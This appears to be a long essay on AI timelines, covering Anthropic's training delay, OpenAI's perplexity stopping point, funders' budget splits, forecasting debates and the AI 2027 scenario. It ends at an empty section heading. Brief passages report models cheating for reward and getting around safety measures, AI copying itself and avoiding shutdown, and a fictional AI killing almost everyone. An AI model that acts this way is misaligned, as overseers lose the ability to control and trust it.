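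Anthropic's staffing changes are harder to dismiss. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to give up so many model builders for so long. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day, so investors did not seem to mind.

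The measures did not satisfy people who wanted the company to stop. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its San Francisco office on the day its shares began trading, and Coxon spoke to them. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, whereas Amodei wants to limit its speed. He notes that AI companies have used models for years to write routine code and make chips run more efficiently. He would ban the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor without people taking part or understanding what it does. He thinks AI may soon be able to do this.

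### How much time the delay buys

The day after Amodei's announcement, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of the measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

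The low figure applies only if Anthropic delays one training run while the rest of its research continues. Its researchers can keep testing ideas on existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they have learned since November. Dangerous capabilities would arrive the full six weeks later only if Anthropic and its competitors delayed their research as well as their training runs.

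Amodei had called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring Anthropic's position in the race, whereas the AI Futures Project was measuring when dangerous AI arrives. Both could be right, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead even if it delays dangerous AI by only a weekend. The project's estimate also leaves out Anthropic's stated reason for the delay, which was security. If the extra security prevents theft of the next model, the six weeks could be worth a great deal without postponing any capability.

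By the group's reckoning, the waiting period does more. The table gives its median estimates of how far two milestones would move.

| Waiting period before a new model can be used to improve AI | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

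Both rows assume that the wait applies throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. The second row also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. But the difference between a wait and a single delay makes sense, because a late training run sets a company back once, while a waiting period applies again to every new model. In the table, the second milestone moves by nearly twice the length of the wait.

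The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that the right choices could make it very small. Lifland and his colleagues think that reaching a very small risk would take many years of slower development, even if AI helps with the safety research. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains that Amodei asserts that careful work will make AI turn out well but doesn't really argue for it. People who expect superintelligence on the same day could still disagree about how long the safety work will take.

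Competition with China makes the disagreement more important. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so if the United States slowed down alone, the slowdown could last about a year at most before Chinese developers caught up. That is only the lower end of what Amodei hopes for, and far less than the AI Futures Project thinks necessary. Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls while pursuing an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the AI Futures Project would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind.

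The two sides also differ over what a law should limit. Amodei wants the government to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute companies may use for AI research. A regulator could apply such a cap without deciding whether a particular model was dangerous, but the cap would also slow harmless research.

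### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman responded with their own proposal: AI companies should agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and pass each limit only when their safeguards are good enough. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The standard came from an essay Pachocki had published on 22 November, which The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes.

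Pachocki's yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, usually a word or part of one. If it always gave the correct fragment a probability of 50%, its perplexity would be 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. At 25%, its perplexity would be 4. In general,

perplexity = e^loss, where loss = the average of −ln(probability given to the correct fragment)

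so a better model has a lower loss and a lower perplexity. Researchers measure this after pretraining and before the later stages of training.

OpenAI says it has tracked the score privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5 it has used its own internal code as the test, keeping that code out of the training data so that models can't memorise it. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. When the loss reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Between those two points, the typical probability given to the correct fragment (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to 47%. Because a small change in the score can accompany a very large change in what a model can do, any limit would need careful measurement.

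Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross the first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review. As with if-then commitments, companies could follow the plan without agreeing on when advanced AI will arrive, but they would have to trust one another's measurements.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures but pointed out that each company measures loss on its own code, so the figures can't be compared. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so the same model could be over the limit on one company's code and under it on another's. A company could also stay under the limit by choosing a harder test. An outside body could solve both problems by testing every model on the same secret text.

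Kaplan also objects that perplexity misses whatever a model learns after pretraining, a problem that a common test would not solve. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but on Anthropic's internal capability index GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. If companies agreed to limit only pretraining, Kaplan expects they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". One reason for concern, according to the people who spoke to Mills, is that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn a reward, including by getting around safety measures.

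Kaplan's figures show that perplexity cannot be the only limit. It could still be useful alongside others, such as a limit on the compute used for reinforcement learning, because a company that stopped improving pretraining would lose one important source of progress.

Neither objection depends on when dangerous AI will arrive. Kaplan and OpenAI's leaders disagree about what to measure and how competitors would behave after accepting a limit. They also disagree about who should check. Neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief, while Kaplan wants evaluators working inside each company.

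## Research groups and funders: dividing effort between early and late arrival

A charity that wants AI to go well must divide its money and staff between projects that help within a year or two and projects that take a decade. Tests of next year's models help most if AGI arrives soon, while training students to become researchers helps most if it arrives late. People who disagree about the date will therefore want to divide the same budget differently.

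### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, disagreed widely about timelines. In a podcast recorded in early 2025, two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, discussed when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett thought their views were probably the two extremes at Epoch. They estimated that Barnett expected change in about a third of the time Erdil did, and that Amodei expected it in about a third of the time Barnett did.

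They agreed about more than you would expect from those numbers. Both expected most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work rather than from the scientific geniuses Amodei describes. Both also thought the abilities hardest to automate are ones almost everyone has. People differ enormously at chess, which suggests evolution never optimised them for it, and computers overtook them. They differ much less at handling objects or adjusting a plan when something goes wrong, so evolution has probably already made them very good at both.

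Erdil saw much slower progress on these common abilities than on mathematics. His example was Anthropic's Claude, which took about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game. METR's later results for Mythos show that this evidence is out of date.

Part of the gap may come from the two men's initial forecasts. Before he knew much about AI, Erdil might have put the median date for growth of 30% a year two centuries away, while Barnett would have said the late 21st century. Barnett asked whether Erdil's forecasts had only moved earlier. If so, Barnett argued, Erdil should "update all the way", because someone who can predict that next year's forecast will be earlier should adopt it now. Erdil replied that he had not changed his mind often enough to show a bias.

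Erdil admitted to one large error, which was expecting AI revenue to grow far too slowly. He considered revenue more informative than test scores. In November 2023 he had thought leading AI companies might take ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion. Within three years, Anthropic's sales alone were running above $30 billion a year.

On 17 April 2025, Erdil, Barnett and their colleague Tamay Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. "Our goal is to fully automate work," Besiroglu said, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) called the market "absurdly large" because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. They expected automation to bring abundance and higher living standards, and wanted to achieve this "as soon as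 possible".

Nine days later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years. On the podcast he had said maybe 30 years for AI that could do any remote job. The wording differs a little, but the ten-year gap suggests he wasn't firmly committed to either number.

The two researchers at opposite ends of Epoch's range founded a company together. They could do so because they shared a goal, and because developers will pay for training environments now, whether full automation takes 10 years or 35. Someone can also expect AGI late and still want to bring it closer, as Erdil does.

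Critics then objected to that goal. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor" to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Another critic concluded that Epoch's research had been helping work on more capable models. Neither complaint depends on when advanced AI will arrive, and nothing the founders said in public suggests that they left Epoch over timelines.

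### A formula for splitting a budget

Erdil and Barnett could work together without settling their disagreement, but colleagues who share a budget must agree on how to divide it. Two hypothetical grantmakers, Nora and Sam, have $100 million to split between work that helps only if AGI arrives early, say by the end of 2030, and work that helps only if it arrives later. Let p be the probability of early arrival and x the share of money that goes to early-arrival work. Let a and b be the weights given to effort in the early and late cases.

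Returns usually diminish, because a funder supports the best projects first. A common way to represent this is with logarithms, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good. The expected good is then, apart from a constant,

p × a × ln(x) + (1 − p) × b × ln(1 − x)

The split is best when moving one more dollar in either direction would gain nothing, which happens when pa/x = (1 − p)b/(1 − x). Solving for x gives

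best share for early-arrival work = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

| | Chance of early arrival | Best share for early work if a = b | Best share for early work if a is twice b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 70% | 70% | 82% |
| Sam | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Average of their forecasts | 45% | 45% | 62% |

If effort counts equally in both cases, each person's best split matches the probabilities in their forecast. The compromise of 45% does less harm than it might seem. By Nora's forecast, it is as bad as losing 12% of the budget and spending the rest as she wishes. By Sam's forecast, the equivalent loss is 13%. If Sam got his way, the equivalent loss for Nora would be 44%, and if Nora got hers, it would be 41% for Sam. Both therefore have good reason to settle near the middle if the alternative is a coin toss over who decides.

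The result depends on diminishing returns. If every dollar did as much good as the last, it would be best to spend everything on early work when pa is larger than (1 − p)b, and everything on late work otherwise. A small charity is roughly in this position because its own spending barely changes the total, so it can sensibly specialise even when the field as a whole should hedge.

The formula also assumes that early-arrival work is useless if AGI comes late, and vice versa. But many projects help in both cases, and Nora and Sam can fund those without arguing.

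### What averaging forecasts does

Averaging forecasters' probabilities works much better than averaging their dates. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo was at OpenAI and Cotra at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. The three medians average 19 years, but a funder who planned for that date would be unprepared for arrival in 4 years or in 40. Averaging the probabilities takes both possibilities into account. Kokotajlo saw a 50% chance of arrival within four years, so the group's average must be at least about 17%, even if the other two put the chance at zero. Likewise, Erdil's median means the average chance of a wait longer than 40 years is at least about 17%.

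An average forecast is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, because some people guess too high and others too low. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament with 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that have since resolved. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation.

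But an average can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. Superforecasters had estimated a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had estimated 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Any average of those two figures is also far too low. If Nora and Sam read the same newsletters and trust the same experts, their average may contain the same errors.

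Averaging estimates can also understate the combined evidence. Suppose Nora and Sam both start at 50%, and each then finds separate evidence that raises the estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3, so the two together make the odds 49 to 9, or about 84%. Colleagues should therefore compare their evidence before they average their estimates.

The split also depends on whether they average their budgets or their forecasts. When a is twice b, averaging Nora's and Sam's preferred budgets gives 58% for early work, while averaging their forecasts and then applying the formula gives 62%. The difference is small in this case but drastic with constant returns, because the averaged forecast of 45% would send all $100 million to early work, and Sam's forecast would have no effect on the budget.

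### Whether effort counts for more if AGI comes early

Nora and Sam could agree on p and still disagree about a and b. Many people who work on AI safety think a is larger. A post in Multiplier summarises two reasons given by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research. If AGI comes soon, few other people will have worked on its dangers, so each person's contribution matters more. The work is also easier to target, because the companies, methods and politicians involved will probably be ones people already know about.

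The post starts from a rough estimate, which Greenblatt had endorsed, of when the most important decisions about AI will be made. The estimate puts 15% of their importance before 2029. The post then multiplies the weight of that period by three and divides the weight of the period after 2036 by three.

| Period | Importance of decisions | Weight for influence | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
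| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

A person might be deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make her 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. On the unweighted figures, she gives up 15% and gains 18% (40% of 45%), so the degree is narrowly worthwhile. After weighting, she gives up 44% to gain 17%. The result depends on the multipliers, which are weakly supported. The author took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and says they may be totally wrong.

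Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that people can switch from short-term plans to long-term ones if AGI is slow to come, but can't easily do the reverse. Delaney also points out that the choice depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may see most of the danger in unusually early arrival, and should prepare for that. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may see the best hope in late arrival, and work on making the most of it. Weighing these and other points, Delaney leans towards acting on the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of having arrived, which is earlier than the median.

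The first argument for focusing on late arrival is that more resources may be available by then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They belong to the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers and has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times larger by 2035 than in 2027. People would also understand the problem better by then, and might be able to use AI systems to do research. But governments and other funders might already have taken on the best projects.

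MacAskill and Taylor argue that preventing AI from seizing control is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, another factor they say most people forget. To estimate how likely that is, each multiplied four probabilities: avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of judgement or bargaining. For 2027, Taylor's figures were 76% × 97% × 57% × 50%, or 21%.

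| Year AI automates AI research | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, but they lead to nearly the same advice because only the ratio between years matters. Taylor's value for 2035 is 29% higher than for 2027, and MacAskill's is about 54% higher. Leaving aside how likely each date is, a researcher should therefore focus on 2027 only if she could reduce the risk of a takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as in the 2035 one. They think people who can start useful work at once may well meet that condition. They doubt that funders do, since money is hard to spend well in a hurry, and suggest that funders focus closer to 2035. They also warn that the ranking could reverse if they redid the estimates on another day.

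If this is right, an organisation may need to devote a larger share of its staff than of its money to preparing for early arrival. A foundation could put its most experienced people on urgent problems while most of its grants went to slower projects.

Toby Ord, a philosopher whose median date for transformative AI is 2038, wants preparation for both early and late arrival. He can't rule out arrival within nine months, and thinks governments should hedge against that while also building institutions, treaties and movements that take many years, according to Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Wiblin's list of mistakes from the interview includes choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. Even if early arrival would make a five-year project worthless, someone who sees a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years should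 still expect the project to keep 80% of its value. This is a reason to consider slow projects, but it doesn't show that they are better than urgent ones.

### Coefficient Giving's separate team

Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, has done more to prepare for early arrival without committing all its resources to it. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published in early September, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote that the organisation had committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. In a recruitment post that spring, Coefficient Giving (2026) had expected to spend about that much on AI safety and biological risks together.

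The head of grantmaking gave shorter timelines as one reason, having come to expect advanced AI sooner because of faster progress, the rise of AI agents that write code and the growth of AI companies' revenue. But the head of grantmaking remained uncertain and thought most of the organisation's work would be worth doing even if advanced AI arrived late.

The other reason was that Coefficient Giving expects much more philanthropic funding to arrive and wants organisations to be large enough to use it. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, Coefficient Giving considers a dollar now worth more than a dollar in two years. Someone whose median estimate for the arrival of advanced AI is late could accept that argument too.

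In 2025 Coefficient Giving set up a team under Claire Zabel to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The team finds and carries out projects that would be especially helpful in that case, according to its profile of Zabel. The other AI teams each cover a subject and "hedge across different possible timelines". Having a separate team means that somebody prepares for early arrival even if most colleagues expect it later, and that grantmakers don't have to agree on a date before they fund anything.

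Little else is public. Coefficient Giving does not say in its account how much of the budget the short-timelines team controls, what probabilities its grantmakers assign to early and late arrival, or who decides when they disagree. The 2024 survey shows that it has asked staff about related questions, but not that it used the answers to set budgets.

The organisation's approval process suggests that it makes many decisions one grant at a time. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organisation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's planned AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation. This speed is valuable if AGI is near, but the process may also let two people who share an unusual forecast fund a project most of their colleagues would reject.

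Coefficient Giving's budget is growing so fast that one team can gain money without another losing it. It calls staff time the main limit on its work, so disagreements about dates may affect what grantmakers investigate more than how much they spend. The grants are useful whether advanced AI arrives early or late. Epoch AI, whose staff had disagreed widely, received a renewal of $68 million over three years, partly to study the economics of AI.

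Funders in other fields seem to have adjusted less. In August 2026, a grantmaker who funds alternatives to meat argued in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that such funders should at least make more grants that would still be worthwhile if AGI comes early. The post compares them with global health and climate funders, who were unprepared for Donald Trump's return to office even though the chance of it had been about 50%.

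### 80,000 Hours' bet

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find careers that do good, announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well. Niel Bowerman posted the announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The nonprofit had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had also advised on other causes such as pandemics and nuclear war. It now planned to write almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI, though its older articles would stay online and its job board would still list some other roles.

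80,000 Hours said its reason was that AGI by 2030 was "plausible", much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It gave no probability, so the wording is compatible with very different forecasts, as is the wording in Google DeepMind's safety plan. 80,000 Hours also saw a chance to influence AGI before governments and companies settled the laws and norms around it.

A funder following the formula would rarely put nearly everything on early arrival, but 80,000 Hours was choosing to focus on AI more than it was choosing a date. Helping someone into an AI safety career in 2026 is still useful if AGI arrives in 2040. 80,000 Hours also suggested that somebody might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, and named existing groups that covered other causes. It admitted that its choice would leave those causes more neglected, and that it was "taking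 a bet" that might not pay off.

Harnes, a commenter, asked why it had not created a separate brand for AI careers, which would have kept its reputation as a more neutral adviser. Many people also discover effective altruism through causes such as global health, and Harnes wondered what would happen to that route. This objection holds even if AGI arrives in 2030, because it concerns the value of a trusted general adviser.

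Another commenter, untanglerfish, accepted that the change might be right but suggested that 80,000 Hours promise in advance to return to its wider focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a stated test by 2030. Contracts and safety plans use similar triggers. 80,000 Hours had said only that it would look for signs that the plan was going wrong, and that it would need fairly strong reasons to change course.

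80,000 Hours promised to review its priorities after 2025, and no reversal has become public. The pace of AI progress since then has made a reversal less likely. That pace also supports the forecast behind the group's decision to narrow its work, but is little evidence of whether the group needed to narrow it so much.

### Whether discussion narrows the gap

Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same prior beliefs must assign the same probability to an event once their estimates are common knowledge. This suggests that honest colleagues should not need to compromise at all, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful. Erdil and Barnett, whose estimates began a century or more apart, are an obvious example of people who don't meet it.

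Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested what discussion achieves. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds.

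| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, before the debate | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after the debate | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The gap between the two groups' estimates barely closed, and arguments explain only part of the change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of the attention politicians and the public had paid to AI since GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

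The sceptics were slightly more confident than the worried group that powerful AI would arrive this century. The groups disagreed about what would happen after that, so a funder who arranged a debate about arrival dates would have missed most of the disagreement. The sceptics expected change to be slow because it usually is, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from the many species that died out when a more intelligent one arrived.

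The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow a typical pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Economic effects in the next few years, though often debated, were not strong cruxes.

The study was small, and its organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so ordinary colleagues may converge more. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and its staff helped to find the worried participants, who may not be typical of experts. A broader survey is a little more encouraging. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had done research with their opponents whether anyone had changed their mind, and about 34% said yes,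 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars could often run an experiment together, and no experiment can show now what will happen in 2100.

Waiting for results may not settle the argument quickly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI went on to make on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%. The experts did clearly better on these AI questions, but across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy also had no clear relation to how dangerous they thought AI was.

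More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will depend partly on what Bostrom counts as AGI.

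## Publishing a date: AI 2027 and Anthropic

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate had eight weeks to ask one another what their numbers meant, but most people encounter a forecast as a single year in a headline. Two of the best-known dates for advanced AI are for about 2027. Anthropic gave one to the US government in March 2025, and the other is in the title of AI 2027, a scenario published that April. In both cases, people closely involved have also given later dates.

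### A scenario named after one author's most likely year

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. He wrote *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one ending the AI kills almost everyone, and in the other people slow down in time to keep control. When Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, asked what the group was trying to do, Lifland replied that they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

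The authors disagreed about the date. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Lifland's was 2030 for a superhuman coder, meaning AI that outperforms the best programmers, and 2031 for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at almost every cognitive task, a higher standard than many definitions set. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, which announced the scenario on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that he and other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

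The title year was therefore earlier than any median they gave. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began but moved to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year and, Alexander admitted, "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

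The most likely year, or mode, can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. This forecaster could honestly name 2027 as the most likely year while giving an 80% chance that AGI will arrive later.

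The scenario format suited the AI 2027 team, whose members disagreed about when AGI would arrive, because each author only had to find the story possible. When they began the first draft in January 2024, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was eleven years later than Kokotajlo's.

### How the forecasts moved

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
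| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved his date to 2033 after the team corrected its forecasting model and after METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. He moved it to 2035 after early results from a new model.

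In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their date, in some accounts from 2027 to 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that these reports compared different kinds of number. The earlier figure was the most likely year, while the later one came from running a new model with every setting at its median value, which can give a different year from the median forecast. The project's website also displayed Lifland's settings by default, and several newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

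A fair comparison uses the same person, statistic and milestone. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as the group assumes, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half. These are large changes for nine months, but about half or less of what the headlines suggested. Both men had once expected AGI much later, with Kokotajlo's 2018 forecasts implying a median of about 2070 and Lifland's median in 2021 at about 2060.

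The authors revised their forecasts again in April 2026 and later in the year, when their dates became slightly earlier. By then they preferred a method based on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. Their milestone was AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one, the gain from AI, doubles at a steady rate:

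months until the milestone = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, from mid-2026 to spring 2028. Anthropic's employees had put their own uplift at about 4 in an April survey. Starting from 4 instead of 2 shortens the wait to about 13 months. The result depends heavily on an estimate that people often get wrong, as METR's trial with programmers showed.

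The authors also judged that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the speed in their scenario. They thought they had been accurate about the automation of coding in early 2026, but wrong to expect China to combine its AI companies' efforts by the middle of the year.

The same update clarified that the forecasts assume developers go as fast as they technically can. Earlier, some authors had assumed this even though the group's published notes implied that it was allowing for slowdowns. The dates in the table may therefore rest on slightly different assumptions, and a deliberate pause of several years would not by itself prove the newer forecasts wrong.

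### Whether the title misled readers

The authors counted almost a million visitors to the scenario's website within weeks. One critic had planned to ignore the work and wait for its predictions to fail, but the story kept spreading, so he studied the forecasting code. He suspected that people took the scenario seriously because it combined a compelling story with research that only seemed rigorous. A model that looks precise can make one vivid future seem more certain than its authors believe it is.

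The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027 and had emphasised its uncertainty several times in the original. It has since added a paragraph on this to the foreword. It still thinks AGI might be built soon and that people should prepare for that. A commenter on the post sympathised, saying that forecasters have little control over how a mass audience understands probabilities, but suggested using standard wording for different levels of confidence.

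The reply is fair to people who read the whole scenario, but many more will have seen only the title, and they could easily mistake a year with no probability beside it for the date the authors expect. The title may also damage the authors' own credibility. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, many people will conclude that the forecast failed, although Kokotajlo thought a later date more likely than not even when he published it.

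### What Anthropic told the government and the public

Anthropic gave its date in March 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on a national AI plan. The company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and said such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The system could also use any interface that a person doing digital work can use, work through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

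Anthropic gave no probability for this forecast. In the same submission, it asked for tighter controls on chip exports, government testing of AI models, and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. An early date made each request more urgent, but that doesn't show that the company chose the date for that reason.

Eleven months later, Amodei was less definite. If the 50% hunch he described to Patel is taken literally, his median is about February 2029, two years after the official window. That is later than even his slowest plausible case, in which the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028. He may have been describing his instinct in one answer and his considered doubts in the other.

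Amodei also told Patel why he put the chance of arrival within ten years no higher than 90%. About half of the remaining 10% was for disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed chip factories. The other half was for the chance that AI would struggle with tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery as fundamental as CRISPR, the gene-editing method. He was more confident about software, and expected AI to handle programming jobs from start to finish within one or two years.

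He also complained that people had misread his 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He said this had come true at Anthropic and among many of its customers, but some listeners had thought he meant that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He placed several milestones between those two, including AI that does 90% of a programmer's tasks and AI that does all of today's tasks. A forecast for the first milestone is therefore little help in predicting when, or whether, the last will arrive.

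Anthropic co-founder Kaplan told The Guardian in December 2025 that people would have to decide at some point between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI train its own successors. He also said AI would be capable of most white-collar work in two to three years, or between December 2027 and December 2028. It is hard to see why AI that could surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027, as Anthropic officially forecast, would need another year to manage most office work. Kaplan may have expected progress to come later than that forecast implied, or he may have allowed for the mundane practical skills that office jobs require.

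### What investors heard about profit

Anthropic's financial forecast was more cautious. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing investor documents, that the company expected to break even in 2028, more than a year after it expected powerful AI. Both forecasts can be sincere, because a company that expects AI to improve quickly has reason to spend its revenue on the next model, and customers need time to adopt the current one.

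Anthropic reached positive cash flow about two years before the break-even date it had reportedly given investors, but it is not yet consistently profitable. Its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, or 8% of revenue. The company still had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half as a whole, according to a report in The Register quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*, and it made another loss in the third quarter.

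### The official forecast in December 2026

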